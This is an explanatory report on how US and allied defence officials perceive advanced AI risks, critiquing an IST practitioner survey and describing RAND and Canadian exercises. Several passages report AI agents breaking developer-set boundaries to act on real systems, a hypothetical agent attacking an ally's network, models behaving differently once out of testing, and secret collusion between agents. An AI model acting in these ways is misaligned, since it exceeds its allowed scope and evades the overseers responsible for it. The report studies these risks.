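# How military and defence decision-makers understand the risks of advanced AI

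## Which decision-makers and which risks are meant?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort satellite images, plan supplies, defend computer networks and, in some weapons, pick out targets. Much of this software does one narrow job. Defence ministries have recently begun to adopt general-purpose models as well, the kind behind commercial chatbots, which can write code, summarise intelligence reports and operate other programs. "Advanced AI" means the most capable of these models and the more capable ones expected to follow. Private companies build nearly all of them, so the people who decide on their military use are mostly judging technology they did not make.

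A claim such as "military leaders worry about AI risk" can mean very different things, depending on who the leaders are and what they think might go wrong. Most research on the subject comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense (DOD), also called the Pentagon, has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.

### Four groups of decision-makers

Political leaders, including presidents, defence ministers and the legislators who vote on military budgets, decide how quickly the armed forces adopt AI and which uses to forbid, such as letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon. They seldom see a system at work, so their beliefs about where the technology is heading and what rivals are doing with it matter more than their opinion of any one product.

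As commanders, generals and admirals decide whether a unit uses a system in an operation, how long a human has to check its output, and what happens when it behaves oddly. They are also accountable for the result, which gives them a reason for caution that ministers may feel less directly.

The officials who buy and approve systems work between those who set policy and those who fight. They are programme managers, engineers, lawyers and testers. Their work includes test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which means showing that a system does what it should under the conditions in which it will be used. At the Pentagon, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads much of the work on AI. Officials there also have six "Responsible AI tenets" from a 2021 memo, which are commitments on how the department should build and use AI. Officials are unlikely to test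 for a type of AI failure they have never heard of.

Operators are the intelligence analysts, drone crews, air defenders and staff planners who use the finished product. Many of them work with a decision-support system, software that makes recommendations an operator may accept or reject. They may have only seconds to choose. Operators show automation bias when they rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject advice they should accept. Trainers aim for calibrated trust, which means trust that matches the system's actual reliability.

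People move between these groups over a career, and researchers often mix them. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, pooled the answers of military officers, civilian officials and academic experts. The average of such pooled answers may not describe any one group well.

### Six meanings of "risk"

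The most familiar danger is technical failure, in which the software does its job badly. For example, an image classifier trained on photographs of armoured vehicles in a desert may label a tractor as a tank when a brigade uses it over snowy farmland, even without enemy interference. In a foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the think tank's head, Philip Reiner, wrote that one lesson of the Pentagon's early AI projects was that algorithms fail where the data is dirtiest and the testing falls short, and when the stakes are highest.

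An adversary can misuse AI without any such failure. In July 2026 Google briefly released a tool that let anyone generate false satellite imagery. Within a day, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, fabricated pictures of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, had appeared. The Federation of American Scientists had warned days earlier that the same tool could produce a picture of a missile base on alert. If a commander moved forces in response to that picture, the mistake would result from a tool working as its user intended.

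Over-reliance begins with the operator. An air-defence crew might have half a minute to decide whether a radar track is a hostile missile or a friendly aircraft. If the software labels it a missile and has been right in every exercise so far, the crew might fire without a second check, even when the label is wrong. A more accurate classifier would make such errors rarer, but it might also make crews less ready to catch the ones that remain. Training and display design are at least part of the remedy.

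Another risk is that conflict between states escalates faster than people can follow. For example, two warships from rival navies, both with automated defences, might pass in a strait. If one system treats a manoeuvre as preparation to fire and readies its weapons, the other could respond in kind, and the captains might learn of the exchange only when it is nearly over. Competition to build the technology could also bring states closer to war, though more slowly. Jim Mitre, who directs work on global and emerging risks at RAND, a research organisation with a long history of defence work, told a US Senate subcommittee that a race for superiority might trigger the conflict it was supposed to deter. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he compared the danger to the nuclear arms race.

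Misalignment means that a system pursues ends its designers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Defence writers often discuss the two together, but they can occur separately. A crew may notice a misaligned system and switch it off at once, and people may lose control gradually by handing over tasks until nobody remembers how to do them. In July and August 2026, several of the most capable models, operating with some autonomy, broke through the boundaries their developers had set and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list the cases, which include a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test by the AI company OpenAI. In a similar military case, a cyber unit could tell an AI agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks on its own, to attack a practice network, and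 the agent could go on to attack an ally's live network.

Discussion of this danger is often about systems that do not yet exist, or whose existence people dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds them. Definitions vary from survey to survey, and forecasts based on different definitions are about different events. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, for example, asked about systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence "in all domains", which is a stricter standard than "most".

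The last danger is falling behind a rival. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top one per cent of humans. If a hostile state had such a model first, it might find and exploit the weaknesses in its enemy's networks in a single overwhelming cyber attack. He also described a slower version, in which a military loses its advantage because it adapts late as AI shifts the balance between forces that hide and forces that search, or between a few precise weapons and a mass of cheap ones.

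Fear of falling behind conflicts with most of the other fears. Six more months of testing make a technical failure less likely, but an official who thinks mainly about China also sees them as time lost to a rival. So two officials can both tick "very concerned about AI" on a questionnaire and want opposite policies.

An official can also be alert to one of these dangers and unaware of another. The five problems Mitre lists are a sudden "wonder weapon", a shift in the balance of power, AI as a tutor for amateur weapon-makers, AI as an independent actor, and instability from the race itself. These cover falling behind, misuse, loss of control and conflict between states. The list omits unreliable target classifiers and over-trusting crews. That is fair in testimony about AGI, but a senator who knew the subject only from that hearing would not have learned of them. Conversely, a colonel who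 has watched a classifier mistake tractors for tanks may insist on strict accuracy tests and never ask whether an AI agent might behave well under test and differently afterwards. Some of the practitioners who answered Tkeshelashvili and colleagues thought that their own community overestimated AI in some areas and underestimated it in others.

The political scientist Robert Jervis offered a general explanation of such blind spots in his 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception*. He argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold, and to perceive what they expect. An officer who has spent twenty years watching a rival's arsenal will probably read news of a misbehaving AI agent as a story about hacking or careless engineers, because those categories are familiar.

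### Why beliefs matter apart from the facts

Much of the vocabulary for studying leaders' beliefs comes from Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Jervis distinguished the world as leaders see it, on which they base their decisions (the "psychological milieu"), from the world in which their policies take effect (the "operational milieu"). Leaders who mistake a neighbour's defensive build-up for preparation to attack may respond with their own build-up and create the hostility they imagined. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues extend this argument to AI, suggesting that leaders who misjudge what it can do may rely on it too heavily in one field and dismiss it in another, whatever its true abilities.

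People who cite the argument tend to leave out a condition. Jervis treated whether perceptions matter as an open, empirical question, and held that students of foreign policy need to examine them only if people see the world in significantly different ways and act differently as a result. He quoted a remark by McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, about the Viet Cong attack at Pleiku in February 1965, after which the United States began to bomb North Vietnam. "Pleikus are streetcars," Bundy said, meaning that if you are waiting for one, it will come along. The attack determined little more than when the bombing began. Similarly, if rivalry with China would drive any American government to adopt military AI quickly, the private beliefs of a particular defence secretary would explain very little.

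Another scholar, Arnold Wolfers, made the strongest version of this objection. He wrote that everybody in a burning house runs for the exit, so nobody needs to study their individual decisions. Jervis replied that if international situations were so compelling, leaders would not hesitate between policies or argue among themselves. Americans in authority do argue about military AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe how contract talks between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic broke down in early 2026 over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance, and how members of Congress then proposed laws to impose similar limits. So the situation does not dictate a single response. It is harder to show that *beliefs about risk* produce the disagreement, since people who see the same facts may still differ in their values or interests.

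Jervis asked both whether differences in policy come from differences in perception and whether a perception that everyone shares departs from reality. The second question matters a good deal for AI. If all the officials in a ministry overlooked the same danger, researchers who surveyed them would find agreement and no sign of a problem, unless they compared the answers with an outside measure of the facts.

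He also suggested that different influences may dominate at different stages of one decision. Domestic politics may determine when a policy changes, bargaining inside the bureaucracy may determine which options reach the top, a leader's predispositions may determine which option is chosen, and organisational routines may determine how people carry it out. This is a good reason to treat the four groups of decision-makers separately. A president's fear of losing control of AI has little effect if the officials who write the contracts do not share it or know what to test for.

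### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have to infer beliefs from what people do and write. A reasonable ranking of the evidence on how someone will judge an AI system when something depends on it, from strongest to weakest, is behavioural experiments, exercises, attitude surveys, budgets and staffing, and public statements. This ranking is a matter of judgement and would change for a different question.

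In an experiment, researchers randomly vary one thing, such as whether a machine's advice comes with a confidence score, and compare what people do. Because people are assigned to groups at random, researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to that change. In a conjoint experiment, researchers use a survey to randomly vary several features of a described system, such as its error rate and the degree of human oversight, and measure how much each feature affects opinions. This isolates the reasons behind a preference well, but respondents are only giving opinions about a described system, so it is weaker evidence of how people would act than a test in which they must accept or reject a recommendation.

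Exercises and war games put a team through an invented crisis under time pressure. They include the effects of rank, argument and fatigue, which a questionnaire leaves out. But organisers usually run a scenario a few times at most, with no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether a different team would have done the same. The script also limits what can be learned about the players. If no AI system misbehaves in the scenario, the exercise can't show whether anyone would have noticed such misbehaviour.

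Surveys reach more people and cover more dangers, and they are the practical way to collect probability estimates from many officials. But they record only what people are willing to tell a researcher. A question about loss of control may also introduce the idea to someone who had never considered it, so a high level of stated concern is poor evidence of prior awareness. Nor can respondents report assumptions they do not know they hold. In *Cognitive and affective constraints on the decisionmaker*, a RAND review of Jervis's book, DeLeon (1977) highlighted that policymakers rarely recognise their own preconceptions, let alone how these affect their decisions.

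Many surveys of officials also use a convenience sample, meaning respondents who were easy for the researchers to reach. Researchers cannot generalize from such a sample to all officials. People who find AI interesting or alarming are probably more willing to spend forty minutes answering questions about it.

Budgets and staffing are harder to fake than words because they cost money. A ministry that has ten people testing AI and a thousand buying it shows something about its priorities. A budget should rank first as evidence of an institution's priorities, but it is a poor guide to what any one person involved believes, because it comes out of bargaining among many people, often a year or more before the money is spent.

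Public statements come last because speakers choose them for an audience. A defence minister who doubted whether his forces' AI was reliable would have good reason not to tell the enemy, or the legislators who fund the technology. Speeches and strategies are still the best evidence of the official position, which subordinates have to work with whether or not their superiors privately believe it.

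### Cadets and retired officials as stand-ins

Serving leaders seldom take part in experiments because they are few and busy, and a frank answer could embarrass them or their government. Scholars of international relations have often recruited students, members of the public and paid online workers instead. *Elite Experiments* (2021), an article on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, found that elites were more willing to take part when they were assured of anonymity and ethics board approval, and when they understood what they would gain. But if participants are anonymous, outsiders cannot check who answered or compare the answers with what those people later did in office.

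Cadets at military academies are a convenient substitute for serving decision-makers. They are in one place, know something of military life and will soon be officers, so an experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy, can provide some evidence of how officers take advice from AI. Retired generals and former officials have the experience that cadets lack, and they can usually speak more freely than those still in post.

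It is uncertain whether such substitutes respond as serving leaders would. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer gathered 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on elites and on ordinary people. The two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons, about 12 per cent, after a correction for the false positives that so many tests produce. That seems to justify using stand-ins. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked the result in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* and found it fairly robust, although the share of significant differences rose to 23 per cent when they dropped unsuitable comparisons and pooled similar ones.

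Guntermann and Lenz also found that only 28 of the experimental treatments had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 on the elites. When a treatment affects neither group, the two will look alike however different they are. Among the 30 treatments that affected elites, the public responded differently in 19. This higher figure probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting treatments with a clear effect on elites also selects cases where chance inflated that effect. Guntermann and Lenz also caution that the numbers are small. It remains plausible but unproven that leaders respond like everyone else.

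Kertzer's comparison also does not show whether retired officers can stand in for serving ones, or cadets for generals, which are the substitutions that matter most for military AI. He counted both current and former politicians, civil servants and officers as elites, so his results cannot show whether retirement changes a person's judgement. He also did not compare cadets with generals. He found that the foreign-policy attitudes of elites and the public were much more similar after he adjusted for demographic differences, with the correlation between them rising from a range of 0.38 to 0.80 to a range of 0.76 to 0.90. But no statistical adjustment can correct for the age difference between cadets and generals, because cadets are nearly all young adults and a sample of them would include no one around fifty-five.

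Cadets who take part in studies lack the experience of command and of having been responsible when a system failed. They are tolerable stand-ins for the junior officers who will soon use decision-support systems, but much worse ones for a defence minister. Retired officials lack current knowledge, which matters a lot when the technology changes within months and some of the relevant information is secret.

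## What do US national security practitioners think about AGI and loss of control?

In 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published what were, to their knowledge, the first figures on what American security officials expect from AGI. For the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), they asked 111 people, most of whom had worked in the US government, when AGI would arrive, how likely people were to lose control of AI, and how much risk of catastrophe they would accept. The answers are good evidence that a group of experienced practitioners takes loss of control seriously. Fewer than half of the respondents had ever worked in the Pentagon, so the survey is weak evidence of how common that view is there.

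### Who answered the survey

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) launched the project in October 2025 with money from the Future of Life Institute. That month, the non-profit published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with the results. If the funder's concerns had an effect, it was probably on the choice of questions. The project page, *AI Risk Barometer*, listed a catastrophic loss of control among the topics before anyone had answered. It also explained that the project was modelled on an episode from the Manhattan Project, when the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the odds that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. IST wanted to know how officials would weigh a comparable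 gamble on AI.

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, IST sent 350 survey invitations through its professional networks and asked the people it reached to suggest others. Of those invited, 111 (32 per cent) completed the survey, which had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes. Respondents received $150 each. Sixteen of them answered in an interview, where they may have given more socially acceptable answers than they would have alone. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured options near the top of each list. The researchers acknowledge these limitations and warn that their convenience sample probably over-represents people who already see AI as an important policy issue.

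The survey's main strength is the seniority of its respondents. About 87 per cent had served in government, for a median of ten years, and they included former under secretaries and retired generals. Bridget Williams, a co-author from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, said at the launch that her organisation had previously struggled to reach such people. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) also records her saying that many of them were still in government.

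IST paraphrases most of its questions rather than printing them, and it usually gives percentages without saying how many people answered. A count such as "97 respondents" is therefore an estimate that assumes all 111 participants answered the question.

### When they expect AGI

Under the survey's strict definitions, AGI-like systems match humans in every domain, and ASI-like systems significantly surpass them in every domain. Respondents gave the years by which they thought AGI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving. Their best guesses, meaning their 50 per cent years, had a median of 2032; 63 per cent of respondents named that year or earlier, and 80 per cent named 2035 or earlier. The median 90 per cent year was 2040, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

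The median best guess for when AGI would lead to ASI was 2038, six years after the median of 2032 for AGI. IST puts the median gap at five years. Both figures can be right, because the median of respondents' individual gaps need not equal the gap between the two medians. Twenty respondents said that the step to ASI would never happen.

Seventeen respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as a 90 per cent year that came before their best guess. The researchers kept only the best guess for these people, which seems reasonable. Another two had written their years in reverse, and the researchers corrected the order. If about 15 per cent of respondents could not express their uncertainty coherently, the exact probabilities that the group gave elsewhere in the survey also deserve some scepticism.

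### How likely they think loss of control is

IST asked respondents for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The press release adds "with no way to regain it". The median answer was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or higher.

The median is a poor summary here, because answers clustered towards the low and high ends and few were close to it. About a quarter of the group thought the chance was 15 per cent or lower, and another quarter thought it was 75 per cent or higher. People that far apart would presumably want quite different policies.

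The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) misstated this result in its press release, which said that 33 per cent of respondents "expected that scenario to occur". The 33 per cent is an estimate of the scenario's probability, and if every respondent had given that estimate, none of them would have expected the scenario to occur. Mauro reports that the survey's lead author said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but half of them put the chance at about one in three or lower.

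Some of the spread may come from the wording. One respondent might picture an AI agent that escapes from a test and runs on somebody else's computers for a week, while another pictures a permanent end to human authority. The phrase "no way to regain it" should exclude the week-long escape, but people half an hour into a questionnaire do not always weigh every clause. Such an escape had also become much easier to imagine by the time IST published, because OpenAI released its account of the breach at Hugging Face on 21 July, six days after the survey closed. The lead author expected that the summer's incidents would have changed the results, and they are unlikely to have made people less worried.

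Non-response is a bigger problem than wording. If all 111 respondents answered the question, about 97 of them put the chance of loss of control at 10 per cent or more. Another 239 people on IST's list did not respond. If none of them would have gone as high as 10 per cent, the share among all 350 people invited would be about 28 per cent. If all of them would have, it would be 96 per cent, and if they had split evenly, about 62 per cent. The two extremes are unlikely, but the survey can't rule them out. To narrow the range, IST would need to know something about the people who declined, such as where they worked, or persuade a small random sample of them to answer a few questions. Even then, the result would describe only the 350 people IST found through its contacts.

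Respondents were also divided on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical. IST asked the 42 people who chose to answer its cybersecurity section whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28 per cent were somewhat confident, and 26 per cent were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, at 48 per cent, said that it depended entirely on how people had built and deployed the system. That is probably the most defensible answer, and it means that the people who write the contracts and run the tests have a large influence on the risk.

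### How IST arrived at 61 per cent

In the survey's best-known finding, 61 per cent of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. IST derived this figure from two separate questions.

Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, choosing from ranges such as 1 to under 5 per cent. About 26 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or higher, and according to the press release, 40 per cent put it at 5 per cent or higher. Most thought the chance of human extinction within 50 years was below 1 per cent.

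The other question was about the highest risk of catastrophe society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. Of respondents, 35 per cent chose a limit below 1 per cent, while 26 per cent would accept a risk of 5 per cent or more, including 12 per cent who would accept at least 20 per cent. Almost a quarter said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

The researchers then compared each respondent's estimate of the chance of catastrophe with the highest chance that person would accept. For example, a retired official who put the chance between 5 and 10 per cent but would accept less than 1 per cent would have an estimate above her own limit. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, about 25 (45 per cent) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 (16 per cent) put it in the same range, and 22 (39 per cent)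 put it in a lower one. In total, 34 people (61 per cent) put the risk in the same range as their limit or a higher one.

The nine people who chose the same range for both the risk and their acceptable threshold make the difference between a majority and a minority. Someone who chose "1 to under 5 per cent" twice might believe that the risk is 1.5 per cent and be willing to accept 4 per cent. IST's phrase "at or above" covers such cases, but the report sometimes omits "at". For example, according to the title of a chart in the appendix, "most experts" placed the risk above their acceptable threshold, but in IST's own data 25 out of 56 did.

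The 61 per cent figure may also depend partly on the answer options. IST mentions no range lower than "below 1 per cent". If that was the lowest option in both questions, everyone who chose it as their limit counted towards the 61 per cent, because no estimate of the risk could fall in a lower range. Nearly half of the people who named a limit (35 out of every 76) chose that range. If the same share of the 56 did, they would make up about 26 of the 34 people counted in the 61 per cent. Much of that figure would then come from people who will tolerate almost no risk and who may not think a catastrophe is likely.

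Their position can still be reasonable, because a 1 per cent chance of 10 million deaths is equivalent, on average, to 100,000 deaths, and few defence programmes would continue after a forecast like that. But half of these practitioners would accept almost no risk, so the 61 per cent figure does not show that most of them think catastrophe is probable, though it is easy to read it that way. The figure also does not describe the whole sample. The 34 people are 31 per cent of the 111, and the views of the 55 who did not give two usable answers are unknown.

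The answers on catastrophe are also somewhat hard to reconcile with those on loss of control. The median answer for irreversible loss of control within ten years was 33 per cent, while a majority put the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent. A respondent who gave both answers could put the chance that losing control would lead to 10 million deaths by 2050 at no more than about 15 per cent (5 divided by 33). This view is coherent if loss of control means something slow and undramatic, such as handing over so many decisions that nobody can take them back. Respondents may also have answered the two questions in different moods. The published data do not show which explanation is right.

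### Threats and red lines

When IST asked respondents to rank the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51 per cent included automated disinformation. Security weaknesses in AI systems and the gradual ceding of human agency to AI each received 39 per cent.

These rankings are a better guide than the probabilities to what officials would spend money on, because respondents can call several threats quite likely but have to choose between them when ranking. On this evidence, gradual loss of control is a serious worry for a large minority, though it comes well behind the more familiar fear of what an enemy might do. Some 87 per cent of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from openly available data, but only 6 per cent ranked this among the top three threats.

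Respondents' top concern about military uses was that AI would speed up operations beyond human commanders' ability to control them, which 62 per cent put in their top three. Weapons that kill without human authorisation had the next highest average rank, followed by the loss of American technological superiority to an adversary's AI. Commanders can lose control of a system that acts too fast even when it follows its instructions, so this problem differs from that of an AI pursuing the wrong goal. The remedy is to slow the system down or limit what it may do without human approval.

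IST also asked which red lines respondents would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command, control and communications on its own | 89% |
| AI must not start military action that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
| AI must not conduct cyber operations on its own | 67% |
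| AI must not escalate a military operation on its own | 65% |
| AI must not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| AI must not carry out mass surveillance | 52% |

Support for the nuclear line was nearly unanimous, and a US Senate committee approved a similar rule in July 2026. Support for the other lines was much lower. Only 56 per cent proposed a ban on lethal force without human authorisation, which is surprising because the same group ranked such weapons highly as a risk. Those who left it out did not necessarily oppose it. Some may have been thinking of the defensive guns that already fire automatically at incoming missiles, since few navies would give those guns up.

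A rule that humans must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would not prevent much of what respondents fear, even if it were followed perfectly. A president who ordered a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have followed the rule. In an optional section on nuclear weapons, which 42 people answered, 62 per cent ranked erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three dangers, and the same share ranked automation bias under time pressure among them. Respondents most often described an accidental scenario, in which a false warning during a crisis leads to a launch that nobody intended. Half of the 42 thought the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command systems outweighed the benefits, and 21 per cent took a positive view.

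The 111 respondents were almost evenly split on the general trade-off between speed and safety. A balance was preferred by 38 per cent, while 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed, which is the priority in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. In their foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner wrote that respondents' preferences were already tilted towards caution, though the difference between those favouring safety and those favouring speed was about three people.

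Respondents agreed more about which systems developers should not prioritise. IST asked them to choose among four combinations of high or low autonomy with general or narrow purpose. Only 10 per cent wanted developers to prioritise general-purpose systems with high autonomy, the combination closest to AGI. Most respondents nonetheless expect this kind of system to arrive within about a decade.

### What they disagreed about in their own words

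Respondents could also write comments, which show disagreements that the percentages don't capture. The researchers used language models to sort the comments into themes, then read the full text to check the result. They seldom report how many people held a given view, so it is unclear how many respondents "several" refers to.

Respondents disagreed most deeply about whether AGI is a useful idea at all. One wrote that AGI and ASI are not "useful constructs to inform policy". Others suspected AI companies of bending the definitions to attract investment. A military planner who agrees might say that the armed forces should judge each system by what it does, and that debating superintelligence distracts from present problems such as classifiers that fail in snow. Other respondents thought that a breakthrough to AGI was inevitable and that ASI would quickly follow. One wrote, "We are fighting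 the war of 2023 still." For this group, judging systems one at a time means always preparing for the previous system.

Some sceptics about AGI still worry about the risks of AI. One respondent thought people were "vastly overestimating the gains" from current AI and vastly underestimating the dangers. Others focused on language models making things up, and one argued that no intelligence or security decision should be based on AI while it remains so unreliable. Such sceptics may want stricter limits on today's systems than enthusiasts who expect AGI by 2030.

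Practitioners were similarly split on loss of control. Some considered it improbable, or thought that people could manage systems that have no will of their own. Others considered it one of the most serious and neglected dangers. Several of those who worried about it described a gradual erosion rather than a sudden revolt, in which an organisation might forget what it had handed over to AI, lose its backup procedures without noticing, and find that its staff could no longer do the work. This would be hard to catch because the organisation would appear to be running well at each step.

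Respondents also disagreed about whether the security community fears AI too much or too little. One complained that leaders' attention to risk "limits our ability to innovate", while another thought AI would become dangerous sooner than people expected. Some wanted to win the race with China, while others would put resources into arms control even if this meant less capable systems. In the closed questions, 61 per cent supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10 per cent opposed them and 17 per cent were uncertain. Fourteen people chose "Other", and most gave qualified support. Some doubted that it was feasible to design or enforce such agreements.

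The commenters came closest to agreement on the government's institutional weaknesses. People who disagreed on the odds of losing control still thought that the government had no threshold or procedure for deciding how to respond to a warning sign, and that it lacked the expertise and testing capacity to check companies' claims. If they are right, the dispute over the odds may matter less than it seems, because the government could not act on a warning whichever side had the better forecast.

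### How much of this applies to the defence department

About 97 respondents had served in government, and 47 per cent of those, or roughly 45 people, had worked in the Department of Defense at some point. This group includes civilians and officers, some of whom had since left the department. IST does not break down any result by employer in the main text or the appendices. It does say that opinions on AI's greatest opportunity divided along professional lines, but gives no numbers.

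If all 111 respondents answered the question on red lines, about four did not propose the rule on nuclear decisions. Even if all four came from the Pentagon, 41 of the 45 Pentagon respondents (about 91 per cent) would have proposed it, so the finding holds for the defence respondents too.

The same method gives a less precise result for loss of control. About 14 people put the chance below 10 per cent. Even if all of them were among the 45 defence respondents, 31 of those 45 (69 per cent) would have put it at 10 per cent or more. The defence respondents' median is much less certain. It would be 15 per cent or lower if they were the 45 least worried people in the survey, and 75 per cent or higher if they were the 45 most worried. Neither is likely, but the figure of 33 per cent still can't be quoted as the view of defence officials. IST has the data needed to calculate the defence median and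 has invited other researchers to analyse them.

The respondents with defence experience were also unusual for defence officials, and a breakdown of the results would not change that. Of all respondents, 85 per cent dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their current role, and more than 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. At most about eight of the 111 had not, so at least 37 of the 45 with defence experience had. The sample includes almost no one like an infantry colonel or a shipbuilding manager who has never attended a meeting on AI, yet such people will make many of the decisions about how the armed forces use it.

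The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive called the survey a high-quality snapshot of the fears and expectations that drive AI policy conversations. That is fair, but most people in the defence department do not take part in those conversations. All the respondents were also based in the United States, so the survey does not measure opinion in Britain or China.

### What officials did in exercises

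Exercises show how officials reason together once they accept that a danger has arrived, which IST could not measure. They cannot be used to estimate how many officials expect the danger to arrive, because the organisers decide in advance that the scenario will include it.

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry met in Ottawa for a day of discussion under a rule that nobody would be quoted by name. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures for 2030 that the participants received. In one, AI stops improving but spreads through the economy. In another, it comes close to AGI, and society depends on it in fragile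 ways. The other three contain superintelligence: several controllable systems in competition, a single controllable system, or one that nobody can control.

The participants worked in groups to list the dangers of each future and what governments might do. Their discussion of the future without further progress may be the most relevant to defence ministries now. They thought the spread of existing systems would be enough to transform national security, and that security services might miss the change because of institutional inertia. In the near-AGI future, they worried that people would lose skills once machines did the work, a concern some of IST's respondents shared a year later. They also raised the possibility that autonomous agents would collude, which was fairly speculative in March 2025. By September 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues included secret collusion between agents in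 a list of things the summer's incidents had shown to be possible.

When the Ottawa groups discussed superintelligence, they returned to the risk of war between states. Several participants said the main risk of a single system under American control was nuclear confrontation, since a rival might strike before the gap in power became too wide. They added that a rival might do so even if the system did not exist, because if it believed the United States was about to have one, "the perception is the most important thing". This is close to Jervis's argument that leaders act on the world as they see it. Some participants called the same system under Chinese control the worst thing that could happen, and the group named no benefits. These officials and experts thought it mattered a great deal who controlled the system, even though the scenario guaranteed that someone did.

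Participants feared that middle powers like Canada would be caught between competing blocs, a danger few people in Washington have reason to dwell on. Cass-Beggs and da Mota concluded that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. They note that this recommendation does not necessarily reflect every participant's view, and they chose the scenarios partly to illustrate neglected risks. Canadian officials spent a day discussing superintelligence in practical terms, but this does not show that they expected it.

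RAND has run many more exercises, in a series it calls "Day After AGI". The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of the main security departments meet without the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an immediate crisis and a sign of where AI is heading. Someone plays the national security adviser and leads the discussion, and the players must work out what the event means and recommend a response.

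Each session lasts two hours. Rich Girven, a member of the team, said they had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025. Players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. He counted more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. A later page, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the total in the hundreds.

The largest of these exercises with published participant numbers dealt with misuse and accident, rather than an AI pursuing its own aims. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. The players faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI, which is close to the threat that IST's respondents ranked highest. Governments already have agencies and plans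 for pandemics, so officials can draw on what they know.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), also published by RAND, covers four sessions of an exercise about a different crisis. Running one scenario four or ten times lets the organisers see whether different groups respond in the same way, though repetition alone does not make an exercise an experiment.

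*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar game played by European officials, with one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, between 15 and 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals had used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyber attacks, and the officials had to respond over two rounds. They faced an awkward choice that was not part of the American survey, because restricting the dangerous model would also mean restricting a national investment.

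## What do defence leaders and official strategies say the main risk is?

American defence leaders say in public that the main risk of AI is adopting it too slowly and falling behind China. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 makes this official policy, and officials repeated the view that September, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. Congress has considered a wider range of risks and ordered the Pentagon to study AGI and whether commanders could override it.

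### Why public statements are weak evidence

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. He may well believe it, but he was speaking to legislators who vote on his budget, and Chinese officials could read his words too. Suppliers also pay attention. Within weeks of the January strategy, the law firm Holland & Knight was explaining to defence contractors what it meant for their business, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

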